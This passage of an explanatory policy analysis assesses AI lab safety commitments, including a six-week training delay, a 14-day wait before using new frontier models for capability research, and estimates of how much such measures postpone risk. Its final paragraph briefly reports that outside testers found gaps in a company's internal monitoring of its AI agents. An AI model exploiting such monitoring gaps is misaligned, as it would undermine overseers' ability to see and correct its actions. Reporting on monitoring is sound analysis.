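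The training delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI capabilities. In its reaction to Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated a median postponement of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, one company that slows almost to a stop achieves only about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. A short delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, a benefit that an estimate of lost time doesn't measure.

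Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This is closer to the numerical commitment that was missing in 2025, though it sets a number of days rather than a share of labor. If Anthropic finished a new model every three months, the wait would cover about 15 percent of the time. Its agents could keep doing capability research with the previous model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much better the new model is. The company hasn't promised to use the new model for safety work during those two weeks.

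In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and the company then widened its coverage. AI developers have more cheap engineering labor than anyone else, so a shortage of it probably doesn't explain such gaps.
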